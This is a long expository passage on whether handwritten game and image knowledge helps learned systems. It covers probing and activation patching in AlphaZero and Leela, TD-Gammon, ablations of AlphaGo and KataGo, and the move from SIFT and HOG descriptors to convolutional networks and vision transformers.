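For many concepts, probes did badly on every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, their accuracy rose over roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probe for Stockfish's total score had an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. AlphaZero was never given that score, so self-play alone had produced features from which a linear probe could recover most of it. A second training run gave very similar results.

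Some concepts behaved differently. An opponent's threat of mate in one became easier to detect all the way through the network. Stockfish's score for threats was easiest to predict in an early layer, and then became much harder to predict. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in accuracy in a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind language models. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". Probing can't establish that, because later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear rule can't read.

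In 12 of the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. This is Shannon's problem of scoring a position halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's search continues until the captures are over, but AlphaZero's can stop in the middle, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe's errors in these positions are therefore better evidence about Stockfish's score than about AlphaZero's features.

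McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value, its own estimate of the result, from a weighted sum of human concepts, passed through a function that keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. With only piece counts as inputs, the weights settled close to the usual textbook values after 128,000 training steps. With six of Stockfish's broader terms, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games from different stages of training before he saw these results. He thought the network had only a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and improved mainly in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000.

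His judgment makes it more likely that the concepts are related to how AlphaZero plays. But the fitted weights only show which concepts vary with the value, not how much of the value the six terms explain together or whether the network computes its value from them.

### Decodable and used

The bishop example also shows that a feature can be present but unused. In the score $3.25\,b + v\,h$, $h$ is the unit $\max(0, b-1)$. If $v = 0$, a probe can still read the bishop pair from $h$ perfectly, but the pair has no effect on the score. Setting $h$ to zero in a position with two bishops tests whether the score depends on $h$. With $v = 0.5$ the score falls from 7.0 to 6.5, and with $v = 0$ it stays at 6.5. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) draws the same distinction for chess reasoning in general, where causal evidence requires changing an internal quantity, and nothing else, and seeing the output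 move as predicted.

A probe may also detect the wrong thing because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, a network might compute some other quantity that usually accompanies the concept. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two occur together there as well. Intervening isn't always easy either. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check, so researchers can't change one concept on the board without changing the other. They can change the activations instead, but this may put the network in a state that no real position produces, and its output may then be meaningless.

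### Concepts that nobody had listed

Probes have another limitation, which is that they find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did without a list. They started from AlphaZero's game-tree search, which produces a preferred line of play from a position along with inferior ones. Write $z_t^+$ for a layer's activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for those in an inferior line. They then looked for a list of weights $v$, with as few large entries as possible, such that

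$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

Such a $v$ measures something that the preferred plan has more of. (They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.)

Many vectors satisfy conditions like these without being useful, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others to see whether it could learn the concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they checked whether they could reconstruct each vector better from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. "Novel" therefore means that human games contain less of the concept, as measured by AlphaZero's own network, though some player may well have had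 the idea.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn these concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
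| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. This is encouraging, but "solved" means that the player chose AlphaZero's move, and nobody studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions for comparison, so the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who already look for unobvious moves. They call the study a proof of concept. The experiments with earlier versions of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, and training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped significantly less than training on a concept's own positions.

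One puzzle illustrates these concepts. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. By Shannon's values, White loses material worth three pawns in this exchange. White still ends up better, but would be lost without the pawn on h6. The researchers could describe the moves but, like Samuel's checkers experts, had trouble putting the concept into words.

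*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reviews a newer approach, which breaks activations down into many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers have recovered piece locations and tactical concepts with it. They still have to interpret each direction, but they no longer have to choose the concepts beforehand.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

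Leela's network does some of the look-ahead that a handwritten evaluation leaves to game-tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network's policy, the output that gives each legal move a probability, with the external search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads carry information between squares.

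The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version of Leela did not. In one, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the information it stores on h4 should affect the probability it assigns to the knight move, even though the rook doesn't get there until White's next move.

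To test this, they used activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece added. They required the alteration to affect Leela's choice of move strongly but the weaker network's only slightly, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss its importance. They then copied the activations of a single square, in a single layer, from the altered run into the original one. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role in each puzzle would, on average, have lowered it only to about 37%.

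They also found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, was enough to lower a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe that compares pairs of squares predicted where the player's next move would land with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a network with random weights. The probe alone doesn't establish that Leela uses this information, but the interventions show that it does. Diogo Cruz identified more look-ahead heads in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025).

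This evidence comes from hard tactical puzzles that Leela solves, and covers a single line of play in each. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a real search does, and they did not test the value output. The value output takes its input from the same 15 layers as the policy, though, so Leela's evaluation probably draws on look-ahead too.

### Right answers that later layers override

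A network can compute the correct move in an earlier layer and still output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would choose if its remaining layers added nothing. They selected puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and found 8,648 in which some earlier layer had the correct move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Some of the failures were mates in two. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on the failed puzzles and got much the same results as on the solved ones. Blocking the information about the later move still made the correct move less likely, so the look-ahead was working but something outweighed it.

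The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers bias the network toward safe play. They used Stockfish 8's handwritten terms for king safety and threats to find directions in the activations that make the final policy more cautious, then pushed the activations the other way. The most effective intervention reduced the weight on the opponent's threats in the second-to-last layer, and with it the network solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129, while pushing along random directions had much less effect. This is good evidence that something like caution causes the failures, though Stockfish's terms only approximate whatever the network computes, and the researchers ran these interventions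 on just one network.

The condition on the loss, one of the five, was met. Leela's policy learns to match the moves that its search explores most, and when the researchers ran that search on the failed puzzles, 93% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the right answer. The positions had most likely never occurred in training, so a preference for safety that works in ordinary games carried over to positions where it is wrong. The last layer is valuable in ordinary games, and removing it lowered the policy's tournament rating by about 600 Elo points.

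The failure was also almost entirely in the policy. In 97% of the failed puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy's move.

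## Backgammon and Go: how much game knowledge still helps training

Stockfish's developers added threat inputs because their network has to be small enough to score millions of positions a second. Backgammon and Go programs can use slower networks, but handwritten knowledge has still helped them in training. Researchers have good evidence that this knowledge speeds up learning, but much weaker evidence that it improves a program's final strength.

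### Learning backgammon from self-play

In backgammon, two players race 15 checkers each around a board according to the roll of two dice. A player can hit a lone enemy checker, called a blot, and send it back to the start, or block the enemy's path by holding several points in a row. There are 21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so a program can search the game tree only a few moves ahead and depends mostly on its evaluation function.

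Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a network that learned such a function from self-play. The method is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate towards the one that follows it. Let $P_t$ be the network's estimate, at the $t$-th position of a game, of White's chance of winning. As Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, writes it, each weight $w$ then changes by

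$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(P_{t+1} - P_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\frac{\partial P_k}{\partial w}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, which Tesauro set to 0.1, and $\lambda$ controls how much of the correction goes to earlier positions. He set it to 0.7. Suppose the estimate is 0.60 at the third position and 0.70 at the fourth, so the third estimate was probably too low. Suppose also that raising a particular weight slightly would raise the estimates for the first three positions at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The change is

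$$0.1 \times 0.10 \times (0.49 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.1) \approx 0.003$$

This raises the third estimate by only about 0.0003, but all of the network's weights, about 8,000 in the largest version, change at once. When the game ends, the result (1 for a White win, 0 for a loss) replaces $P_{t+1}$. The result is the only information the network gets from outside its own estimates, and over many games it affects the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

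The signal is much like the one in Samuel's checkers program, but here the weight $w$ may belong to a hidden unit, so the correction also changes the features. The first networks had 198 inputs, which encoded little more than the number of checkers at each location.

Tesauro tested the networks against Gammontool, a conventional program that he thought human experts would beat about 75% of the time. He could compare them with an identical network that learned to copy a human expert's choices, and with Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Neurogammon had also learned from expert games, and its inputs included handwritten features.

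| Program | Inputs | Learned from | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-trained network | Raw board | Expert choices | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon | Raw board and features | Expert choices | 65% |
| Self-play network | Raw board | Self-play | 66.2% |
| Self-play network with Neurogammon's features | Raw board and features | Self-play | 71% |

The handwritten features added about 6 percentage points when the network learned from experts and about 5 when it learned from self-play. Learning from self-play instead of from experts added about 7 points without the features and about 6 with them. These comparisons are rough, because Neurogammon was a separate design and the last network was still improving slowly when Tesauro published. But self-play clearly hadn't made the features redundant. The raw-board network tied with Neurogammon over 10,000 games, and adding Neurogammon's own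 features then made it stronger. In a later thesis on backgammon and three other dice games, Matthews (2006) found that combining raw inputs with derived features produced stronger players.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) lists the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit among the handwritten features. A few lines of code can calculate the probability of a hit exactly by checking every dice roll, whereas a network with 40 hidden units has to approximate it from checker counts.

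The raw-board network found features of its own. Tesauro recognised one hidden unit as a measure of who was ahead in the race and another as a measure of Black's chances of a successful attack. In the first few thousand games, the network learned rules that are linear in the inputs, such as "blots are bad". Later it learned values that depend on context, such as that of the 7 point, which is a useful blocking position early in the game but a liability once a player's other checkers are home.

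The versions with handwritten features came close to the best human players. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The later versions also had far more training and a short search, so the features don't account for all of their strength. The network learned how to weigh the features through training, and its evaluations could differ from expert opinion. With certain opening rolls, nearly all experts had for 30 years moved a checker to the 5 point, at a high risk of being hit. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers more highly, and tournament players soon switched to that move.

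### How much the dice help

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair argued that TD-Gammon succeeded mostly because of the properties of backgammon itself. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998), they replaced temporal-difference learning with a very simple method. They started with a champion network whose weights were all zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and played the two against each other for a few games. If the challenger won clearly, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had released, and their best players reached about 45%. They thought this level of play matched that of Tesauro's 1992 networks.

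Their explanation was that backgammon keeps self-play from stagnating. In chess, a program that plays itself can settle into a narrow style or play for draws, which keeps its weaknesses hidden. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep producing new positions. Early mistakes also rarely decide the game. When their network played itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit each other's pieces, so the network could nearly always learn something from the next move.

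Tesauro replied in the same journal by testing his old networks against Pubeval. His *Comments* on Pollack and Blair's paper (Tesauro, 1998) give scores of 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% for networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units. Pollack and Blair's network had 20, so the fair comparison is between its 40–45% and Tesauro's 55.7%. He put the difference at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments. He also repeated their experiment and reached 41%. The weights were still very small when progress stopped. With small weights, each hidden unit's output is almost a linear function of its inputs, so the network had probably learned only a linear rule.

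The reply answers the question about features better than the question about dice. Random changes to the weights were enough to find a good linear evaluation, but the features that depend on context needed temporal-difference learning. The reply doesn't show that self-play would work as well without dice, and Tesauro had listed their benefits in 1995. Dice force a program to explore, ensure that even random games eventually end, and make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Go has no dice, so Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994) had to add randomness to the choice of moves when they trained a network on it in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*.

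### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group with no liberties is captured. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board by repeatedly threatening to capture it. The group is captured unless a stone in its path lets it escape, so the outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board.

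DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a professional player in 2015, had separate policy and value networks. The policy network's input consisted of 48 planes, each a 19 × 19 grid of numbers. Three showed the stones and the empty points. Handwritten code produced most of the others by counting liberties and possible captures, among other things, or by reading out ladders. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the same policy network on human games with fewer of these planes and played each version against the full one.

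| Input planes | Human moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: stones, and a constant | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12: also how recently each move was played | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20: also liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48: also captures, ladders and others | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

The planes for recent moves add information that the stones alone don't contain, whereas the liberty planes can be computed from the stones. Adding the liberty planes left prediction accuracy unchanged but raised the win rate without search from 30% to 38%. Like the wrong-coloured bishop in chess, liberties may matter most in a few positions that barely affect average accuracy. With search, the last 28 planes added about 70 Elo points.

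Ladders show why a network of this size might need game knowledge. AlphaGo's policy network applied a 5 × 5 filter, which reaches two points in each direction, and then eleven 3 × 3 filters, each adding one point of reach. Its score for a move could therefore depend only on stones at most 13 points away, but a ladder can run 18 points. Without the ladder planes, the network could not have learned to read the longest ladders however much it trained, so the first of the five conditions failed.

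AlphaGo Zero had no such planes. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a blog summary of DeepMind's paper of the same name, lists its 17 input planes: eight for each player's stones, covering the last eight positions, and one for whose turn it is. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and, after three days of self-play, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

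This result doesn't prove that handwritten features hold a program back, though people often cite it as proof, because much else changed. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It combined the policy and value networks into one, with a deeper "residual" design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Its search no longer played games out to the end with a fast, simple policy. During training, the network learned to match the moves its own search selected, so each improvement in the network also improved the search that trained it.

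Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) measured the effects of two of these changes by training different designs on the same self-play games. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about another 600. They also rated an intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's network design, search and learning algorithm but kept the old handwritten features and fast playouts, and began its training from human games.

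| Program | Handwritten features | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

Of the 1,446 Elo points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, 1,119 came while the handwritten features were still in place. The other 327 came when DeepMind removed the features, the playouts and the human games together, so nobody can say how much removing the features contributed, or whether it helped at all. AlphaGo Zero does show that a large enough network can reach superhuman strength without handwritten features.

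DeepMind still built some knowledge into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a network design that matches the grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. Its 20 blocks of layers were deep enough to combine information from across the board, so it could learn to read ladders, but it needed a lot of self-play to do so.

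### What KataGo loses without its Go knowledge

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, allows a more direct measurement. It also starts from random play and uses no human games. Wu (2020) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

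Wu restored some of the inputs that AlphaGo Zero had dropped. KataGo's network receives the stones, recent moves and rules. It also receives planes marking groups with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder would capture, moves that start a working ladder, and areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing. Like Stockfish's threat inputs, these additions can be computed from the network's other inputs. Wu then ran ablations, each repeating about the first two days of training with one component removed.

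| Component removed | Elo | Training needed for that Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Mixture of long and short searches in self-play | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Forced trials of unlikely moves, and their removal from the training targets | 1276 | 1.25 |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |
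| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1168 | 1.55 |

The last column compares each run with the full one. Without the Go-specific inputs and passing rules, KataGo needed 1.55 times as much training to reach 1168 points. The passing rules are two small changes that shorten the end of the game, so the inputs alone account for somewhat less than the 161-point difference.

The six factors multiply to a speed-up of about 9. The four methods that would suit any game contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two kinds of Go knowledge, in the inputs and in the targets, contribute 2.6. Multiplying assumes that the components don't overlap, which Wu didn't test. Even so, Go knowledge helped considerably, although the program learned everything about strategy from self-play.

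The inputs probably helped partly because the early networks were small. KataGo started with six blocks of layers and moved to larger networks during training. By the same count as for AlphaGo, the filters in the first network reached 14 points, too few to follow the longest ladders, although its whole-board layers carried some information further.

### How ownership targets locate a mistake

The ownership and score targets made the largest difference of all, and they give the network no extra input. They change the loss. A game of Go has hundreds of moves but only one result, and the result is a poor guide to which part of the position the network misjudged. Wu therefore also trained KataGo to predict who would own each point on the board at the end. On a board of width $b$, the extra term in the loss is

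$$L_{\text{own}} = -\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat o(l,p)$$

where $l$ runs over the points and $p$ over the two players. The target $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up owning the point, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it. The prediction is $\hat o(l,p)$.

Suppose Black loses on a 19 × 19 board because White captures a corner of 15 points. The network had given Black a 90% chance of owning each of these points, and the correct player a 95% chance of owning each of the other 346. Each corner point adds $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the ownership loss, and each other point adds $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$. The corner is 4% of the board but accounts for two thirds of the loss. The correction at each point is proportional to the error in the predicted probability, so it is 18 times as strong in the corner ($0.9$ against $0.05$).

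The win-or-loss target doesn't show which part of the board caused a wrong prediction. KataGo computes its chance of winning from averages over the whole board, so the correction reaches every point with the same strength. The network can still learn that the corner caused the error, but only by comparing many games, whereas the ownership target identifies the corner after one game.

The score targets work in a similar way. One rewards an exact prediction of the final margin, and another rewards predictions that are close. Wu removed them together with the ownership target, so the 190 points lost reflect the combined effect of removing both. He suggests more generally that when a predicted quantity is a sum or combination of smaller events, training the network to predict those events as well will probably help. Someone still has to know what those events are. In terms of the five conditions,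 the extra targets leave the hypothesis class almost unchanged, but they make a good function easier to find and let the network learn more from each game.

### Faster learning or a higher final level

Two runs that differ by 161 points after two days can still end up equally strong. From when the full run passed a rating of 1168 to the end of the comparison, its computation grew by a factor of 1.55 and its rating rose by 161 points, or about 255 points per doubling of computation. If progress later slowed to 50 points per doubling, the same head start would amount to only 32 points, and it would eventually disappear if both runs levelled off at the same strength.

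Wu's ablations therefore show that Go knowledge speeds up learning, but not that it raises the final level. The ownership and score targets were still helping at the end of the two days, when the programs played at about the strength of human professionals. The targets might therefore help for longer, but Wu didn't have the computing power for longer ablations. Jane Street's announcement of an earlier run similarly says that the score target speeds up learning "at least up to the point we were able to test so far".

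The full runs also don't settle whether game knowledge raises the final level of play. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both searched equally far and their final networks were the same size, but the programs differed in too many other ways to attribute the result to game knowledge. AlphaGo Zero finished above AlphaGo Master without any handwritten features, which counts against the idea that a large network needs them to reach the top. The best evidence for a higher final level comes from backgammon, where adding the features raised the score from 66% to 71%, though Tesauro couldn't tell whether his raw-board networks had stopped improving or were still improving very slowly. A network with 40 hidden units has little room to learn its own features, so the gain probably reflects the network's small size more than the value of game knowledge in general.

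A later KataGo experiment used human knowledge to choose which positions the program practised. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, may be the hardest Go problem ever composed. According to a post on Jane Street's blog, earlier programs missed many of its key moves, and so did KataGo after its 19-day run, because the shapes are so unusual. Wu trained KataGo for another week, with about 70% of its games starting from the problem, mostly partway through variations from human solutions or KataGo's own play, but he never told it which moves people thought best.

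KataGo found most of the surprising moves that human analysts had found, including one of the strangest, which it found in the last few days of training. It also found three new ones, which changed its evaluation from a 3-point win for Black, the best human answer, to a win for White by one or two points. People who studied the new moves tentatively agreed with them. Ordinary self-play had failed on this problem because it almost never produced such positions, so the fourth condition was not met. The human variations supplied those positions. Wu did not test training that started only from the original problem, so it isn't clear whether the variations were necessary or the extra training would have been enough.

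Networks can also fail at something as basic as counting liberties when a position is unusual. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points out that Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, sometimes fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. The commenter attributes this to such networks learning many rules of thumb that nearly always work, rather than a correct way to count. KataGo receives liberty counts as inputs but also misjudges some large encircled groups.

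## Image recognition: learned filters replace designed descriptors

Image recognition lacks two advantages of chess and Go, which have exact rules and let a program generate new training positions by playing itself. Nobody can write down the rule that makes a photograph a picture of a cat, and for a long time people had to label every training example. Until 2012 the best systems used descriptors, which are features that experts design. Within a few years, most of the field had switched to learned features.

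### How a designed descriptor works

The best-known descriptor, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), summarises a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. At each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, then does the same vertically. If the differences are 40 and 30, they form an arrow, called the gradient, with length $\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2} = 50$ and an angle of about 37° from the horizontal.

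The program computes gradients on a 16 × 16 grid and divides the grid into 16 square regions. For each region it builds a histogram with eight directions, 45° apart. It splits a gradient of length 50 at 37° between the two nearest directions, adding 41 to the 45° direction and 9 to the 0° direction. Gradients far from the centre of the patch also count for less. Sixteen regions with eight directions each give 128 numbers.

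These steps keep irrelevant changes in the image from affecting the descriptor. Brightening the whole patch leaves the differences unchanged. Raising the contrast multiplies all 128 numbers by the same factor, which the program removes by rescaling the list to a fixed length. An edge can shift by a few pixels and still fall in the same region. The program also caps each number at 0.2, a value SIFT's designer chose by experiment, so that one strong highlight can't dominate.

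HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) applies the same idea to a larger window. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used it in 2005 to detect pedestrians. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, their feature list has 3,780 numbers (15 × 7 cells × 9 directions × 4 ways of normalising each cell). A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the window "pedestrian" if the total is high. Training sets the weights, as in Samuel's checkers program, but the features stay as Dalal and Triggs designed them. If two windows differ only in something that HOG discards, such as overall brightness, no classifier trained on its output can tell them apart.

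### What a convolutional network learns, and what people still fix

SIFT computes a horizontal difference as a weighted sum of three neighbouring pixels, using the weights −1, 0 and 1 at every position. A convolutional layer does the same kind of calculation, but training sets the weights. Each filter is a small grid of weights applied at every position in the image, with a hidden unit for each position. The next layer applies its own filters to the results.

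The designers still fix two things. Each unit receives input from only a small patch, and all units that share a filter have the same weights. To see how strong these restrictions are, take a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with 3,072 input numbers, and a layer that computes 16 features at every pixel, or 16,384 outputs. Leaving out the offsets, the layer needs this many weights:

| Type of layer | Weights |
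|---|---|
| Dense: every output uses every input | $3{,}072 \times 16{,}384 = 50{,}331{,}648$ |
| Local: every output uses a 3 × 3 patch, with its own weights | $27 \times 16{,}384 = 442{,}368$ |
| Convolutional: the same weights at every position | $27 \times 16 = 432$ |

Locality reduces the number of weights by a factor of 114, and sharing reduces it by a further factor of 1,024. The dense layer can represent everything the convolutional one can, by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the rest. Convolution therefore only narrows the hypothesis class, removing almost all of it on the assumption that useful features are local and mean the same thing everywhere in the image.

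### The 2012 ImageNet contest

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest. Entries sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer was wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error rate of 15.3% for their entry, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The runner-up averaged several classifiers that used Fisher vectors, which combine descriptors from all over an image into one long list of numbers.

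The 15.3% error rate makes the network look slightly better than it was, because it came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of 18.2%. That was still eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's, which also came from averaging several classifiers.

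Many of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters responded to edges at a particular angle and scale, much like the gradients in SIFT. Others responded to blobs of colour, which SIFT can't represent because it uses only brightness.

Convolution and the training method already existed. Researchers had been training layered networks since the 1980s, and Krizhevsky and colleagues later wrote that these had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Earlier collections mostly had tens of thousands of labelled images, whereas the contest supplied 1.2 million, labelled by workers hired online. Two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each trained the network in five to six days. Using $\max(0,x)$ instead of the smoother functions then standard also helped, and made a small test network learn about six times as fast. The hypothesis class had probably contained a good function for two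 decades, but training could not find it, and there was too little data to distinguish it from worse ones.

The 1.2 million labels were not enough to determine AlexNet's 60 million weights. Choosing one of 1,000 categories provides about 10 bits, so the labels provided about 12 million bits in total. Much of the remaining constraint had to come from the prior. AlexNet's convolutional first layer had 34,848 weights, while a dense version would have needed about 44 billion. The designers also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and randomly switched off half the units in two of the dense layers on each example. When either measure was left out, the network fitted the training images but did much worse on new ones.

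### Trading the prior for data

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested the vision transformer, a model without most of the convolutional prior. It cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch can receive information from every other patch, however far away, and training determines which patches influence which.

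The design doesn't specify which patches are neighbours. Each position has its own list of adjustable numbers, and after training, these lists were similar for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column. The network had learned the layout of the grid, and supplying two-dimensional coordinates by hand didn't improve results. Some built-in assumptions about images remain, however, because people choose how to divide the image into patches, and parts of each layer apply the same weights to every patch.

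The researchers trained transformers on three labelled collections and then trained them further on ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) gives results for a large convolutional network on the same collections. Each figure is the percentage of ImageNet images for which the network's top-ranked label was correct.

| First training set | Images | Transformer, large | Transformer, huge | Convolutional network |
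|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 76.53 | – | 81.30 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 85.15 | 85.13 | 85.39 |
| JFT | 303 million | 87.12 | 88.04 | 87.54 |

With 1.3 million training images, the convolutional network led by almost five points. With 14 million its lead nearly vanished, and with 303 million the larger transformer was ahead. The table slightly favours the convolutional network because it processed images at higher resolution. With higher resolution and some weight averaging, the large transformer reached 87.76% after training on JFT. That training took about a fifteenth of the computation used to train the convolutional network on JFT.

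These networks differ in size and training schedule, so a second experiment gives a fairer comparison. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks on random subsets of JFT with the same settings. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of about the same speed when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. Adding a convolutional front end to the transformers helped small models slightly and made no difference to large ones.

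"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" reports that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". In the rigid-body experiments of Brehmer and colleagues, however, built-in symmetry helped at every computing budget. One likely reason is that rotational symmetry held exactly in those experiments, while locality is only roughly true of photographs, where distant parts of a scene can help identify an object. A prior that is only roughly true excludes some good functions, and with enough data that loss can outweigh the prior's benefit.

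### Features learned without labels

By 2025, networks could learn competitive features without labels. Self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the images themselves, for instance by training a network to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision transformer this way. They then froze the network, and a linear classifier trained on its output classified 88.4% of ImageNet images correctly. The best network trained on images with captions reached 89.3%, and the best trained on labels reached 89.5% under a slightly different test procedure.

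The frozen features also worked for other tasks. In object detection, where a program draws a box around each object, the researchers trained a detector with 100 million parameters on top of the frozen network. It scored 66.1 on the standard accuracy measure, about the same as the best rival's 66.0. The rival's developers had retrained their whole network for the task.

A frozen network with a linear classifier has the same form as HOG with a linear classifier. Both use features that are fixed before anyone chooses the final task. The learned features are better even without being adjusted to that task, so their advantage must come from what they compute.

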